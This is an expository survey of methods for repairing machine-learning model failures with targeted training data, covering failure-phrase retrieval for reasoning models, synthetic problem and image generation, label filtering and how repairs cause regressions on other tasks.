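Wang and Chen (2026), in *Where RL Breaks*, used exact phrase search to repair failures in reasoning. They studied reinforcement learning in which a language model writes several attempts at a question, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. To find where the remaining attempts go wrong, they list phrases of three to six tokens (words or pieces of words) that occur in enough attempts and calculate, for each phrase g,

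a(g) = share of attempts containing g that end in a correct answer

The phrases with the lowest scores mark the failing steps. When OLMo2-1B, a small open model, answered school mathematics questions from GSM8K, these phrases included "Let's recheck" (5.6% correct) and "there's a mistake" (6.2%). Late in training, about 7% of attempts contained a phrase from a wider set of these markers. Those attempts succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 44% for the rest. For stronger models on harder questions, the markers often referred to specific operations, such as "the inverse of A".

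A marker does not necessarily cause the failure, since a model may write "Let's recheck" because its reasoning has already gone wrong. The model could often answer these questions, too. For 46% of the questions where an attempt contained a marker, another of the five attempts was correct. During reinforcement learning, overall accuracy rose from 0.2% to 47%, but the share of attempts that contained a marker stayed between 5% and 7%.

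Wang and Chen then search the public training data of the OLMo2 models for exact matches to the marker phrases. They take a passage of about 2,000 tokens around each match and sample equally from the results for each phrase, up to 35 million tokens in total. The original model continues its pretraining on this text and then goes through the same reinforcement learning again. A control uses the same amount of text retrieved with neutral phrases such as "step 1". The table gives final accuracy in per cent for some of the comparisons:

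| Model and test | No added text | Neutral phrases | Failure phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, GSM8K, text added before the last stage of pretraining | 37.4 | 36.2 | 38.2 |
| OLMo2-1B, GSM8K, text added afterwards | 59.3 | 60.0 | 60.6 |
| OLMo2-1B, mixed questions, text added afterwards | 52.6 | 49.5 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mixed questions | 62.4 | 63.4 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed questions | 72.9 | 72.1 | 74.0 |

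Text retrieved with failure phrases beat the control in 10 of 11 settings, though one of those wins used 100 million tokens. The individual gains are small. Repeated runs of the same setting on GSM8K have a standard deviation of about one point. The 2.0-point lead over the control in the first row is therefore about two standard deviations, and the 0.8-point lead over no added text is within the noise. If the settings were independent, at least ten wins out of 11 would happen by chance about 0.6% of the time, but several settings share a model or a set of retrieved text.

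Targeted text did no better than a stronger baseline. Wang and Chen also trained OLMo2-1B on 35 million tokens from MegaMath-Web-Pro, a curated collection of mathematical web pages, without any diagnosis or retrieval. This model reached 60.7% on GSM8K, compared with 60.6% for the one trained on targeted text. They conclude that using a good collection on the right subject, where one exists, takes fewer resources than targeting. Targeting may be more useful for failures that no ready-made collection covers, such as recovering from a mistake.

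It is also unclear whether the added text repairs the steps that led to its selection. After the added training, the number of attempts with "Let's recheck" rose from 591 to 2,166, but their success rate rose only from 5.6% to 6.3%. Over the wider set of markers, success rose from 25.7% to 29.2%, but the control reached 28.7%. Some operations improved far more. For Qwen3-4B, the success rate of attempts with "the inverse of A" rose from 0% to 49.9%. But in one comparison across all the phrases used to retrieve text for that model, success fell from 36.7% to 31.9%. Text selected for OLMo2-1B's failures also helped Qwen3 models, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from the kind of text rather than a match with one model's gaps.

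Before reinforcement learning, training on 35 million tokens of this text raised Qwen3-4B's average score on eight tests from 37.5% to 40.5%, but training on a billion tokens of it lowered the average to 18.8%. Mixing in random documents didn't prevent the drop.

### How few examples can be enough?

A model can need very few new examples if they are present from the start of training. Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, trained small transformers to multiply numbers of up to five digits by numbers of up to three digits. The transformers failed when the first number was longer. But when 50 of the 5,000 first numbers in the training set had 35 digits, the transformers learned to multiply 35-digit numbers too.

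Jelassi and colleagues call this train set priming. Fine-tuning on long numbers later required many more of them and made the networks forget how to multiply short ones. A likely reason is that a network trained only on short numbers learns a method that works only for them, whereas including even a few long numbers from the start means that such a method produces errors during training. The number of long examples needed grew only logarithmically with the size of the training set. Five hundred were enough to cover every length from six to 35 digits.

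The network saw each of the 50 long numbers many times, however. Training passed through the set 15,000 times, with a new second number each time, as the paper describes it. The task also has one exact rule that applies at every length. Photographs of rare objects follow no such rule, so 50 of them may teach a network much less.

The right network design can make long training examples unnecessary. For addition, Jelassi and colleagues found that networks trained on numbers of up to five digits could add 15-digit numbers with up to 98.3% accuracy if they represented the distance between digits. Networks that represented each digit's absolute position scored zero, because they had to learn addition separately for every position. *Position Coupling* (2024) gives digits with the same place value, such as the units digits of both numbers, the same position label. These networks could handle longer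 sums when they were trained on longer examples, and training on sums of up to 160 digits was enough for 500-digit sums.

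## How are targeted examples generated, and how well do they work?

If no pool of data contains red triangles, someone has to make them. Most methods for generating targeted data follow the same five steps:

1. Describe the failure, either in words ("red triangles") or with a set of examples that the model got wrong.
2. Generate inputs that fit the description, by recombining or editing existing examples or by asking a generative model for new ones.
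3. Obtain the right answers. An edited example can keep its old answer if the edit doesn't affect it. Otherwise a stronger model usually supplies one.
4. Filter out examples that have wrong answers or don't fit the description.
5. Retrain the model on what remains, often mixed with the original data to limit forgetting.

A model may improve after these steps just because it received more data. Suppose its accuracy rises from 70% to 75% with 1,000 targeted examples, and to 74% with 1,000 examples that the same generator made without targeting the failure. Targeting then accounts for only one of the five points gained.

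### Recombining training examples

Andreas (2020), in *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation*, generated new examples without a generative model. His rule is that if two fragments occur in the same surroundings somewhere in the training data, either can replace the other elsewhere. Suppose the training data for SCAN, the artificial command language, contains these examples:

| Command | Actions |
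|---|---|
| walk | WALK |
| jump | JUMP |
| walk twice | WALK WALK |

Removing "walk" and its action from the first row leaves a blank command with a blank action, and so does removing "jump" and its action from the second row. The rule therefore treats "walk" and "jump" as interchangeable. Removing "walk" and its actions from the third row leaves "___ twice" and "___ ___". Filling these blanks with "jump" and its action gives "jump twice" with the actions JUMP JUMP. The rule changes the command and the actions together, so the new example comes with its answer.

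Adding such examples raised a standard network's accuracy on the "jump" split from zero to about 87%. These examples teach the network that words of the same class are interchangeable. Maeda and colleagues found that a learner has to assume this in such cases.

The rule can also produce wrong answers. "Walk left" means LTURN WALK (turn left, then walk), and "walk twice" means WALK WALK. Removing "left" and LTURN from the first example, and "twice" and the first WALK from the second, leaves the same surrounding words and actions in both. Taken literally, the rule can then turn "run left" (LTURN RUN) into "run twice" with the actions WALK RUN instead of RUN RUN.

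Andreas's method generates the tested combinations themselves, such as "jump twice". Ruis and Lake (2022), in *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, studied how similar added data must be to the test problem if it omits the tested combination. They used gSCAN, a version of SCAN in which an agent carries out commands in a grid world. One of its tests pairs a familiar verb with a familiar adverb for the first time. An ordinary network failed this test even after training with almost forty times as many adverbs as the original data had. A network with separate modules for tasks such as perception and navigation used the added data better and improved substantially on two gSCAN tests. Related examples may therefore not be enough, and how similar they must be depends partly on the network.

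### Editing photographs

For pictures, the equivalent of swapping a fragment is changing one attribute and leaving the rest alone. In *SafeFix*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for networks that judge whether the person in a photograph is wearing lipstick. They trained the networks on 80,000 photographs and validated them on 20,000. They looked for attribute values that appeared in under 5% of the data and on which accuracy was at least one point below average. For two of the three networks, they chose red hair, brown skin and a sad expression.

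An image generator then redrew training photographs with these attributes. It received a text description and the outlines of the original photograph, so the face and its position stayed roughly the same. Each new picture kept the old lipstick label. The generator made mistakes. In one case it gave the background a reddish tint instead of turning the hair red. A vision-language model therefore answered yes-or-no questions about each picture, such as whether the person had brown skin and whether the lipstick label was still right. About 70% of the pictures passed, and the networks trained from scratch on these and the original photographs.

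The table shows accuracy in per cent over the whole validation set, with 1,000 added pictures:

| Added pictures | ResNet | Vision transformer | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.68 | 85.07 | 89.85 |
| Untargeted, from a text prompt | 90.87 | 85.65 | 89.86 |
| Untargeted, based on outlines and filtered | 90.71 | 85.39 | 89.91 |
| Untargeted, partly covered faces | 90.81 | 87.45 | 90.01 |
| Targeted, from a text prompt | 90.93 | 87.60 | 90.03 |
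| Targeted, edited and filtered | 91.69 | 87.65 | 90.72 |

Targeted edits raised accuracy by 0.9 to 2.6 points over adding no data, but by only 0.2 to 0.8 points over the best untargeted method. With 10,000 added pictures, the vision transformer was more accurate when those pictures were partly covered faces (87.9%) than when they were targeted edits (87.1%). Accuracy also depended on how the pictures were made. For ResNet, adding a filter to targeted text prompts raised accuracy from 90.93% to 91.15%, and editing photographs without a filter gave 91.35%.

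Overall accuracy can't show whether the failing slices improved. After training with 10,000 added pictures, ResNet correctly classified 567 of the 621 red-haired people in the validation set, up from 559. Over the whole set, it classified about 200 more pictures correctly. Red-haired people make up 3% of the set and account for about 4% of the improvement, so their accuracy rose only slightly more than everyone else's. The net gain of eight could also be due to chance if the retrained network classified more than about 16 of the 621 pictures differently than before.

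Xu and colleagues also tried a task with ten kinds of object, adding 100 pictures of pink or fabric objects. Accuracy on pink objects rose from 69.9% to 74.8%, a gain of five correct pictures out of 103. They chose and scored the slices on the same validation set, so the worst slices would tend to look better after any retraining, even if the retraining repaired nothing.

The paper's best evidence for targeting comes from the CLIP network. Red and yellow hair were both rare, but accuracy was low only for yellow hair. Adding pictures of people with yellow hair raised accuracy on yellow hair by 5.1 points, while adding pictures of people with red hair lowered accuracy on red hair by 0.8 points. Rarity alone was therefore a poor guide to which pictures to add.

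### A tree of skills

Benchmarks for language models seldom record in detail which skills each question requires. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a phrase describing the skill behind each question, such as "analyzing geometric relationships using trigonometric principles". Another model turns the phrases into vectors, and a program divides them into clusters, then divides each cluster again. Finally, a language model describes every cluster by summarising the ones inside it. The result is a tree with the whole benchmark at the top, increasingly narrow skills below and single questions at the bottom.

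A node of the tree counts as weak if the model's accuracy on its questions is significantly below a threshold, which was 40% in the repair experiment. Accuracy must also be significantly below the threshold on each child node with at least 20 questions. So if a model does badly on algebra only because of abstract algebra, the program reports abstract algebra as the weakness instead of algebra as a whole. Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of nodes they test, so some nodes may count as weak by chance.

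They applied this to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems, and found nine weak skills. To generate each training example, they picked one of the nine at random and showed GPT-4o mini its description and five questions from its node in the tree. GPT-4o mini wrote a new question and then, in a separate request, an answer. They fine-tuned the Llama model on 128 such examples and tested it on 1,000 questions not used to build the tree. They did the same with DeepSeek-Coder-Base 6.7B on DS-1000, a set of data science programming tasks, and found five weak skills.

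| Test | No extra data | 128 targeted examples |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48.7% | 52.4% |
| DS-1000 | 29.2% | 36.9% |

As a control, Zeng and colleagues had the same generator write the same number of examples from a general description of the benchmark, which makes the comparison unusually fair. The targeted examples raised the MATH score by 3.7 points, 2.5 times the control's gain of about 1.5 points, so targeting accounts for about 2.2 points of the improvement. Training on the targeted examples also worked slightly better than training on questions taken directly from the benchmark.

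But 2.2 points is only 22 questions out of 1,000. The scores also cover the whole test, so they don't show whether the model improved on its nine weak skills. The result on DS-1000 depends on how the program builds the tree. With another clustering method, accuracy reached only 33.4%, almost halving the gain. On MATH, the other method did about as well (52.9%).

### Problems of the right difficulty

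In *SwS*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) generate problems for the kind of reinforcement learning that Wang and Chen used, which rewards successful attempts. They first train a model on ordinary mathematics problems and record its accuracy on each one over time. A problem counts as a weakness if the model's accuracy on it never reaches 50% and trends downward. For their largest model, with 32 billion parameters, 1,905 of 17,545 problems met both conditions.

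A language model lists the concepts behind each of these problems, such as "properties of equilateral triangles". A program then combines concepts from the same branch of mathematics, preferring those that often occur together or have similar meanings. Branches where the model fails more often get more new problems:

new problems in branch i = N × Fᵢ / (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ)

Here N is the total number of new problems and F is the failure rate in each branch. If the only branches were geometry and algebra, with failure rates of 20% and 5%, geometry would get four fifths of the new problems.

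Liang and colleagues generated up to a million problems for each model and kept 40,000. In the experiment with the largest model, checks by other language models removed 78% of the problems that reached that stage. A reasoning model then answered each remaining problem several times, and the program dropped a problem if the most common answer made up less than half of the answers. Finally, the model under repair attempted each problem eight times, and the program kept those it solved two to six times (25% to 75%).

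The reason for the last filter lies in how this kind of training scores attempts:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The reward is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. With two correct attempts out of eight, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely. If all eight attempts are wrong, or all eight are correct, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

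This filter discards every problem that tests a combination the model never gets right, so the method is better suited to skills that the model has partly learned. Easier problems about the same concepts may still pass the filter and help indirectly.

After the first round of training, each model trained for the same number of further steps on either the original problems alone or the original problems plus the new ones. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on eight mathematics tests, including the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a competition with 30 problems each year. The last column gives the gain when AIME scores are averaged over 32 attempts instead of taken from a single attempt.

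| Model size | Original problems | With 40,000 new problems | Gain | Gain with averaged AIME scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 40.4 | 42.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 7 billion | 46.7 | 56.7 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| 32 billion | 60.7 | 68.4 | 7.7 | 4.3 |

For the largest model, much of the reported gain comes from its single-attempt score on AIME 2025, which rose from 6.7% to 40.0%. Its average score over 32 attempts rose only from 24.6% to 31.8%.

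These gains are relative to training with no extra data, so they may partly reflect the benefit of any new problems over repeating old ones. Liang and colleagues did not compare the 40,000 targeted problems with 40,000 synthetic problems generated without regard to the model's weaknesses. In their nearest comparison, they selected existing problems from a large public collection, 40,000 that resembled the 7-billion-parameter model's failures and another 40,000 at random. The problems resembling failures led to higher accuracy. But the model soon solved many of the random problems on every attempt, after which they had no training value, so the selected problems may have helped more because they were harder rather than because they matched the model's weaknesses.

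The model also solved more of the problems it had originally failed, with the largest improvement (20%) in intermediate algebra. Those problems were still in the training data, so this is weaker evidence than success on new ones.

### New questions from a model's mistakes

*Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2025) generated new examples from the mistakes of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. The researchers collected training questions that LLaVA got wrong and GPT-4o got right. GPT-4o then described each picture, suggested why LLaVA had failed and wrote ten new questions with short answers that tested the same weakness. For pictures full of text, the new questions used the original picture, because image generators often garble writing. For other tasks, GPT-4o also described a new picture to go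 with each question, and an image generator made ten versions of it.

GPT-4o rated the results from 1 to 3, and only those rated 3 went into the dataset. This filter removed 5% of the questions about text-rich pictures but 81% of the examples with generated pictures for VizWiz, a collection of photographs taken by visually impaired people. The final dataset has about 554,000 examples.

Ben Melech Stan and colleagues then retrained LLaVA on its original 624,610 examples plus a portion of the new ones. As a control, they added the same number of real examples from the training set for each test. The table shows the percentage of exactly matching answers:

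| Test | Examples added | No extra data | Real examples | Examples based on failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoVQA (text-rich pictures) | 10,074 | 26.7 | 31.6 | 30.8 |
| ScienceQA (science questions) | 5,585 | 70.7 | 70.0 | 71.8 |
| OK-VQA (questions that need outside knowledge) | 9,009 | 57.0 | 54.3 | 61.3 |

Adding the targeted examples raised scores by 1.1 to 4.3 points compared with adding no data. Compared with adding real examples, scores were 0.8 points lower on InfoVQA, 1.8 points higher on ScienceQA and 7.0 points higher on OK-VQA. The OK-VQA result is hard to interpret because adding real examples of the same kind as the test made LLaVA worse. LLaVA's standard training mix already includes OK-VQA questions, so the real examples probably repeated ones already in the mix.

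Another comparison set the targeted data against three synthetic datasets that other researchers had generated without regard to LLaVA's mistakes. With 62,461 added examples, the targeted data beat the best of these by 1.6 to 5.0 points on the three tests in the table. On each of five other tests, one of the untargeted datasets scored highest. With twice as many examples, the targeted data led on four of those five, but by at most 0.6 points.

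The larger advantage on the first three tests may come from similarities in subject and style, since the targeted data was based on those tests' training sets and the other datasets were not. Isolating the effect of targeting would require a comparison with the same number of questions written by GPT-4o from randomly chosen training examples, including ones that LLaVA got right.

Ben Melech Stan and colleagues also tried to repair a single type of failure. They added 10,579 examples based on mistakes in recognising objects and tested LLaVA on six image classification tasks, turned into multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 20.6% to 52.0% on photographs of plants and animals and from 39.6% to 96.4% on telling cats from dogs, but changed by less than a percentage point on three of the other tasks. Guessing between cats and dogs would give about 50%, so the initial 39.6% suggests that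 LLaVA had trouble with the form of the question as well as with the animals. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning the question format.

### Wrong labels

A generator can write a problem that has no right answer. In one synthetic problem from Liang and colleagues, D is the midpoint of side BC, but BD is also 3 longer than DC, which is impossible. The model never gave the supplied answer, 15/2, so the difficulty filter removed the problem.

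To see how well such filters work, Liang and colleagues let a fairly weak model answer 500 existing problems with known answers:

| Rule for accepting an answer | Problems kept | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Take a single attempt | 500 | 80.6% |
| Take the most common answer | 500 | 85.4% |
| Also require that it makes up more than half of the attempts | 444 | 94.4% |
| Also require that the model under repair gives it at least 25% of the time | 407 | 97.5% |

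The last two rules remove 93 problems, about 63 of which have wrong answers. But the 500 problems were all well written, so synthetic problems may have more wrong answers before filtering.

Filtering also helped LLaVA. Its accuracy on ScienceQA was 73.0% with filtering and 72.2% without. On OK-VQA, accuracy without filtering was 58.8%, and Ben Melech Stan and colleagues give two figures for accuracy with filtering, 61.5% and 63.3%. Training on only the lowest-rated examples gave 57.5% on OK-VQA, about the same as using no extra data.

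### Artificial-looking inputs

A network can learn to recognise generated pictures by their unnatural colours or textures and treat them differently from real ones. If every red triangle in the training data came from a generator, the network might get generated red triangles right and real ones wrong. It could also learn a new shortcut by treating these colours or textures as evidence of a triangle. Testing on real pictures can reveal the first problem, and including generated pictures of every shape should reduce the second.

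Basing new pictures on existing ones makes them more realistic. For the pink and fabric objects, Xu and colleagues found that the distance from the features of real pictures was 0.15 for their edited pictures and 0.24 for pictures generated from text prompts alone.

Generated pictures aren't always worse than real ones as training data. When Ben Melech Stan and colleagues replaced a quarter of LLaVA's original training examples with ones that used generated pictures, its scores on most tests changed by less than a point. They also compared training on 62,461 questions about real VizWiz photographs with training on the same number about generated pictures. The generated pictures led to a higher score on OK-VQA (59.4% against 56.9%) but a lower one on InfoVQA (25.8% against 27.2%), which requires reading text.

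### Shared blind spots

A filter can't catch a mistake that it shares with the generator and the model under repair. Suppose all three mistake yellow stars for circles. The generator will label its pictures of yellow stars "circle", the filter will approve them, and retraining will reinforce the error. Requiring the model under repair to give the same label doesn't help either, because it makes the same mistake.

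A generator may be weak in the same areas as the model it is meant to help. GPT-4o mini, which wrote the answers for Zeng and colleagues, correctly answered only 49.1% of MATH questions that apply trigonometry to geometry, and geometry was also one of the Llama model's weak areas. If the new questions were as hard as those in the benchmark, about half of GPT-4o mini's answers to this kind of question would be wrong. The Llama model's accuracy still improved overall, perhaps because the new questions were easier or because the worked solutions were useful despite some wrong final answers.

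Ben Melech Stan and colleagues reduced this risk by starting only from questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, but this excludes any failure that GPT-4o shares with LLaVA. When they replaced GPT-4o as the generator with Qwen2-VL-7B, a much smaller model, the retrained LLaVA did 2% worse on InfoVQA and 6.5% worse on OK-VQA.

The risk should be greatest when a model generates its own training data. Liang and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model write, judge and answer the problems used to repair it. The model rated far more of its problems as good than the separate judges had in the main experiments, and after the first round of training it could already solve almost half of them on every attempt. Average accuracy was 1.2 points higher than with training on the original problems. When AIME scores are averaged over 32 attempts, the gain shrinks to 0.4 points and accuracy on AIME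 falls.

Some tasks have a source of labels that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. The SCAN grammar gives the right actions for any command, a simulator records which objects it placed in a scene, and running a program gives its output. For photographs and open-ended questions, people still have to check at least a sample of the labels.

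## What does a repair fix, and what does it damage?

Retraining can fix some examples and break others. The repair rate is the share of previously failed, held-out examples that the model gets right after retraining. A regression is an example that the model handled before and fails now. The change in accuracy depends on both:

change in accuracy = (share wrong before × share of those fixed) − (share right before × share of those broken)

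Suppose a model gets 95% of its inputs right. A repair that fixes 80% of its errors adds 0.05 × 80 = 4 points of accuracy, but if it also makes the model fail on 5% of the inputs it used to get right, it removes 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 points, for a net loss of 0.75 points. The new errors won't show up on a test set of past failures, because the model already got all of those wrong. A claim that a repair adds no new errors, such as Xu and colleagues make for SafeFix, therefore needs a test on examples that the model used to get right.

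In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, Qi and Wang (2026) measured what a repair fixes and what it damages in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open model with about eight billion parameters that answers questions about pictures.

### Training a model on its own mistakes

Their method, verified failure-driven repair, has five steps:

1. A program writes minimal pairs from existing annotations of photographs. Each pair has one picture and two yes-or-no questions with opposite answers, such as whether a car is above or below a skateboard. The model must answer both correctly. The pairs cover the presence of objects, their colours, spatial relations, counting and negation.
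2. The model answers the questions, and the program collects the pairs it fails. In the larger of two rounds it failed 22.2% of 2.5 million pairs, from 6.7% for counting to 53.7% for spatial relations.
3. Three other models (Claude Sonnet 5, Seed2.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash) answer each question from the picture without seeing the stored label. The program keeps a pair only if the majority agrees with the label on both questions.
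4. Templates turn the annotations into corrective answers, such as "No, there is one truck, not six."
5. The model trains on 12,000 of these pairs mixed with 12,000 general examples, a technique called replay. For two thirds of the replay examples, the target is the original model's own response.

The third step filters out pairs with wrong labels. One of the researchers checked 100 mined failures and found 45 clear model errors, 37 wrong labels and 18 ambiguous cases. The three judges rejected 36 of the 37 wrong labels, but they also rejected 15 of the 45 real errors. In 12 of those 15 cases, a majority of the judges contradicted a correct label. The verified set may therefore leave out some of the hardest failures. Qi and Wang also used these 100 pairs to calibrate the judges, so the judges may do worse on new pairs.

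The corrective answers solve one problem and create another. Training on a bare "yes" or "no" made the model say "yes" too often on RePOPE, a separate test of whether objects are present. But in a longer answer, the first word has little influence on training. Its share of the total weight is

w / (w + L − 1)

where L is the length of the answer in tokens and w is the weight on the first one. At the average length of 10.87 tokens, the share is 9.2% with w = 1 and 16.9% with w = 2, the value they chose.

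### Repair rate and accuracy

On 1,500 held-out failures with new pictures, the repaired model got 82.8% right, averaged over five training runs. The original model got 10.0% right. It had failed all of these pairs during mining, which used a slightly different instruction.

Simple classifiers that learned from the training failures, and saw only the text of the questions, got 73.2% of the same pairs right. Many answers can be guessed from the wording. In the counting pairs, the true number is usually one, so answering "yes" to singular questions and "no" to plural ones solves 78.7% of them. In 281 of the 300 negation pairs, the object is in the picture, so always answering "no" to the question with the negation and "yes" to the other should solve about 94%.

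The repaired model had learned some of these patterns too. With a black image in place of each picture, it still got 47.5% of the pairs right, compared with 1.9% for the original model.

To count regressions, Qi and Wang sampled 747 pairs regardless of whether the model had failed them. One of them labelled these pairs without seeing the stored labels or any model's answers. The table shows the percentage of pairs with both answers right:

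| Type of question | Original model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of objects | 95.9 | 96.6 |
| Colour | 88.0 | 90.3 |
| Spatial relations | 66.7 | 96.8 |
| Counting | 98.0 | 98.8 |
| Negation | 88.7 | 79.7 |
| All | 87.4 | 92.4 |

The original model got 12.6% of pairs wrong. The repair fixed 73.8% of these errors and broke 4.9% of the pairs the model had got right, so accuracy rose by 5.0 points (12.6 × 0.738 − 87.4 × 0.049). All of the gain came from spatial relations, and accuracy over the other four types together fell by 1.3 points.

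The repair made the model better at judging spatial relations from the picture. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 97.5% on pairs whose wording pointed to the wrong answer, a gain the model could not have made from the wording alone. Most of the improvement was on "above" and "below", where accuracy rose from 42.9% to 95.6%.

A repair rate can be badly misleading, as the results for negation show. The repair fixed 88.9% of the held-out negation failures, yet the model's accuracy on negation fell by nine points. Accuracy rose from 89.3% to 93.6% when the object was in the picture, but fell from 88.0% to 65.9% when it was absent. The object was absent in half of the negation pairs in the random sample but in only 6.1% of those in training, so the model had mostly seen negated questions whose answer was "no". In the factor grid, the repair filled one cell with data, and the model applied what it learned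 there to a neighbouring cell where the opposite answer is right. The repair rate didn't reflect this because the held-out failures also included few absent objects.

### Wrong labels and generated data

Skipping the verification step made the damage much worse. Qi and Wang trained another model on 12,000 failures the judges had not checked. Its repair rate was 76.0%, only 6.8 points below the verified model's, but its accuracy on the random sample was 80.8%, well below the original model's. It got 4.0% of the negations about absent objects right. On the standard benchmarks used to guide the method's development, it scored within 0.7 points of the verified model, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

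Generated data could do similar damage if the generator shares the model's shortcut. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) tested this with Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023. They trained one copy to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then trained it further on new examples of the task that a second copy wrote. They tested the first copy on HANS, where judging by shared words gives wrong answers. They expected accuracy to rise on the general task and fall on HANS.

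This happened clearly for only one of six starting models, which differed in how much they had already been trained. In most settings, further training on the original human-written data raised accuracy on HANS more, or lowered it less, than training on the synthetic data. Zhang and Pavlick also counted the examples in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first. Their figures imply that the second sentence followed from the first in 91.7% of such examples in the synthetic data and 89.9% in the original data. Such examples were about twice as common in the synthetic data, but the link between shared words and the answer was barely stronger. When they selected synthetic examples to make that link perfect, accuracy on the relevant part of HANS fell towards zero. The mix of examples therefore seems to matter more than whether a model wrote them, though a single task and an old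 model are a narrow basis for that conclusion.

### Did it help to select failures?

Qi and Wang also trained a model on 12,000 verified pairs chosen at random from the same five question types. The original model had failed 22.9% of them. The table compares single training runs, using a second set of held-out failures:

| Training pairs | Held-out failures | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 87.4% |
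| Random | 74.8% | 92.0% |
| Failures only | 83.3% | 92.8% |

Selecting failures added 8.5 points on held-out failures but only 0.8 on the random sample, where the 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 2.5.

One likely reason is that a random selection already contained many useful failures. The original model gets about a third of spatial pairs wrong, so 2,400 random spatial pairs should include about 800 failures. That was enough to raise accuracy on spatial relations to 96.0%. If the model had got only 1% of spatial pairs wrong, 2,400 random pairs would have included about 24 failures, and looking for failures would probably have mattered far more.

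Part of the 8.5 points also reflects the wording of the questions. On held-out failures about whether an object was present, the model trained on failures answered 35.3% correctly when shown a black image, compared with 3.3% for the model trained on random pairs.

Random pairs also include examples that the model already handles, which can protect against regressions. Simple negations about absent objects ("Is there no dog?" when there is none) made up 23.4% of the random negation pairs but 1.9% of the negation failures. Accuracy on them stayed at 96.0% after training on random pairs and fell to 72.0% after training on failures. But only eight of the 2,400 random negation pairs combined an absent object with a spatial relation, and accuracy on that combination fell from 72.0% to 16.0% after training on random pairs. A combination's presence in the training data protected it, whether or not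 the model had failed on it.

This doesn't make targeting worthless, because both models trained on question types that included the known weakness. Qi and Wang also tried the same amount of data from VisMin, an existing collection of pictures and captions that differ in small ways. It repaired at most 27.0% of the failures and didn't improve accuracy on the random sample. VisMin also differs in its wording and pictures, so this comparison favours their own data. Still, knowing that the model confuses "above" and "below" seems to have been more useful than knowing which pairs it had failed. Random pairs also take less work to verify, since the judges kept 72.5% of them but only 33.1% of the failures.

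Targeting compared more favourably with random selection in *HiBug2*. Adding 500 pictures from the worst slices raised a bear classifier's accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%, while adding 500 random pictures raised it to 81.7%. In object detection, average precision rose from 0.651 to 0.683 with targeted pictures and to 0.655 with random ones. Random selection achieved about 63% of the targeted gain in classification and 13% in detection. These random pictures came from the whole pool, whereas a fifth of Qi and Wang's random pairs tested the skill that needed repair.

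### Damage to other tasks, and what replay prevents

In a single run without replay, the model did slightly better on Qi and Wang's own questions. The repair rate was 84.1% and accuracy on the random sample was 93.6%, both about a point higher than with replay. But on RePOPE, the model answered "yes" to 65.2% of the questions, up from 44.1%, and the share of those "yes" answers that were right fell from 92.4% to 66.6%. On NaturalBench, another test of questions about pictures, it lost 13.8 points. With replay, it gained 2.9 points on NaturalBench, and its RePOPE results hardly changed.

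Replay did not protect tasks that were missing from the replay data. In one test, the model is given two pictures that differ in a spatial relation and has to pick the one that matches a caption, then pick again for the opposite caption. The original model got both right in 74.3% of cases, and the repaired model in 49.6%. A model trained on the replay data alone scored 48.4%, so the repair pairs weren't needed to cause the damage.

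The original model described both pictures before choosing, typically in about 131 tokens. The repaired model just answered "First" or "Second". It often chose the same picture for both captions, which guarantees one wrong answer:

share with both right = share with different choices × accuracy when the choices differ

The original model distinguished the captions 77.2% of the time and was right in 96.3% of those cases, which gives an overall accuracy of 74.3%. The repaired model distinguished them only 51.4% of the time, so its overall accuracy fell to 49.6%, although it was as accurate as before when it did distinguish them (96.5%). Asking it to describe the pictures first recovered an average of 10.7 points, which suggests that it had partly lost a habit rather than an ability.

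Qi and Wang then replaced 1,500 of the replay examples with choices between two pictures, using correct answers from the original model. The first run scored 76.0%, which recovered all of the loss. Over five runs the average was only 62.0%, which recovered about half of it, and the gain over ordinary replay ranged from 2.6 to 28.9 points. The repair rate did not change. Replay can therefore protect a task without weakening the repair if it includes examples of that task, but one successful run is poor evidence that it will.

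### Neighbouring slices and competing shortcuts

A repair may also help or harm slices that share only some of its properties. *HiBug2* tested this by fine-tuning the bear classifier on 20 pictures of white, sitting teddy bears:

| Validation pictures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White, sitting teddy bears | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| Failing slices that share one of these properties | 84.0% | 86.2% |
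| Failing slices that share neither | 82.9% | 79.1% |

After the repair, related slices improved a little and unrelated ones got worse. This is weak evidence, since the paper reports only one repair and the first row may rest on as few as 16 pictures. All the new examples also had the same label. If the related slices contain more teddy bears than the others, a model that gives that label more often would produce the same pattern. The paper attributes the losses to overfitting, which replay might have reduced.

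Removing one shortcut can also make a model depend more on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues demonstrated this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022) with UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which a network must distinguish city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car 95% of the time. Many of the existing methods they tried reduced reliance on one shortcut but increased reliance on the other.

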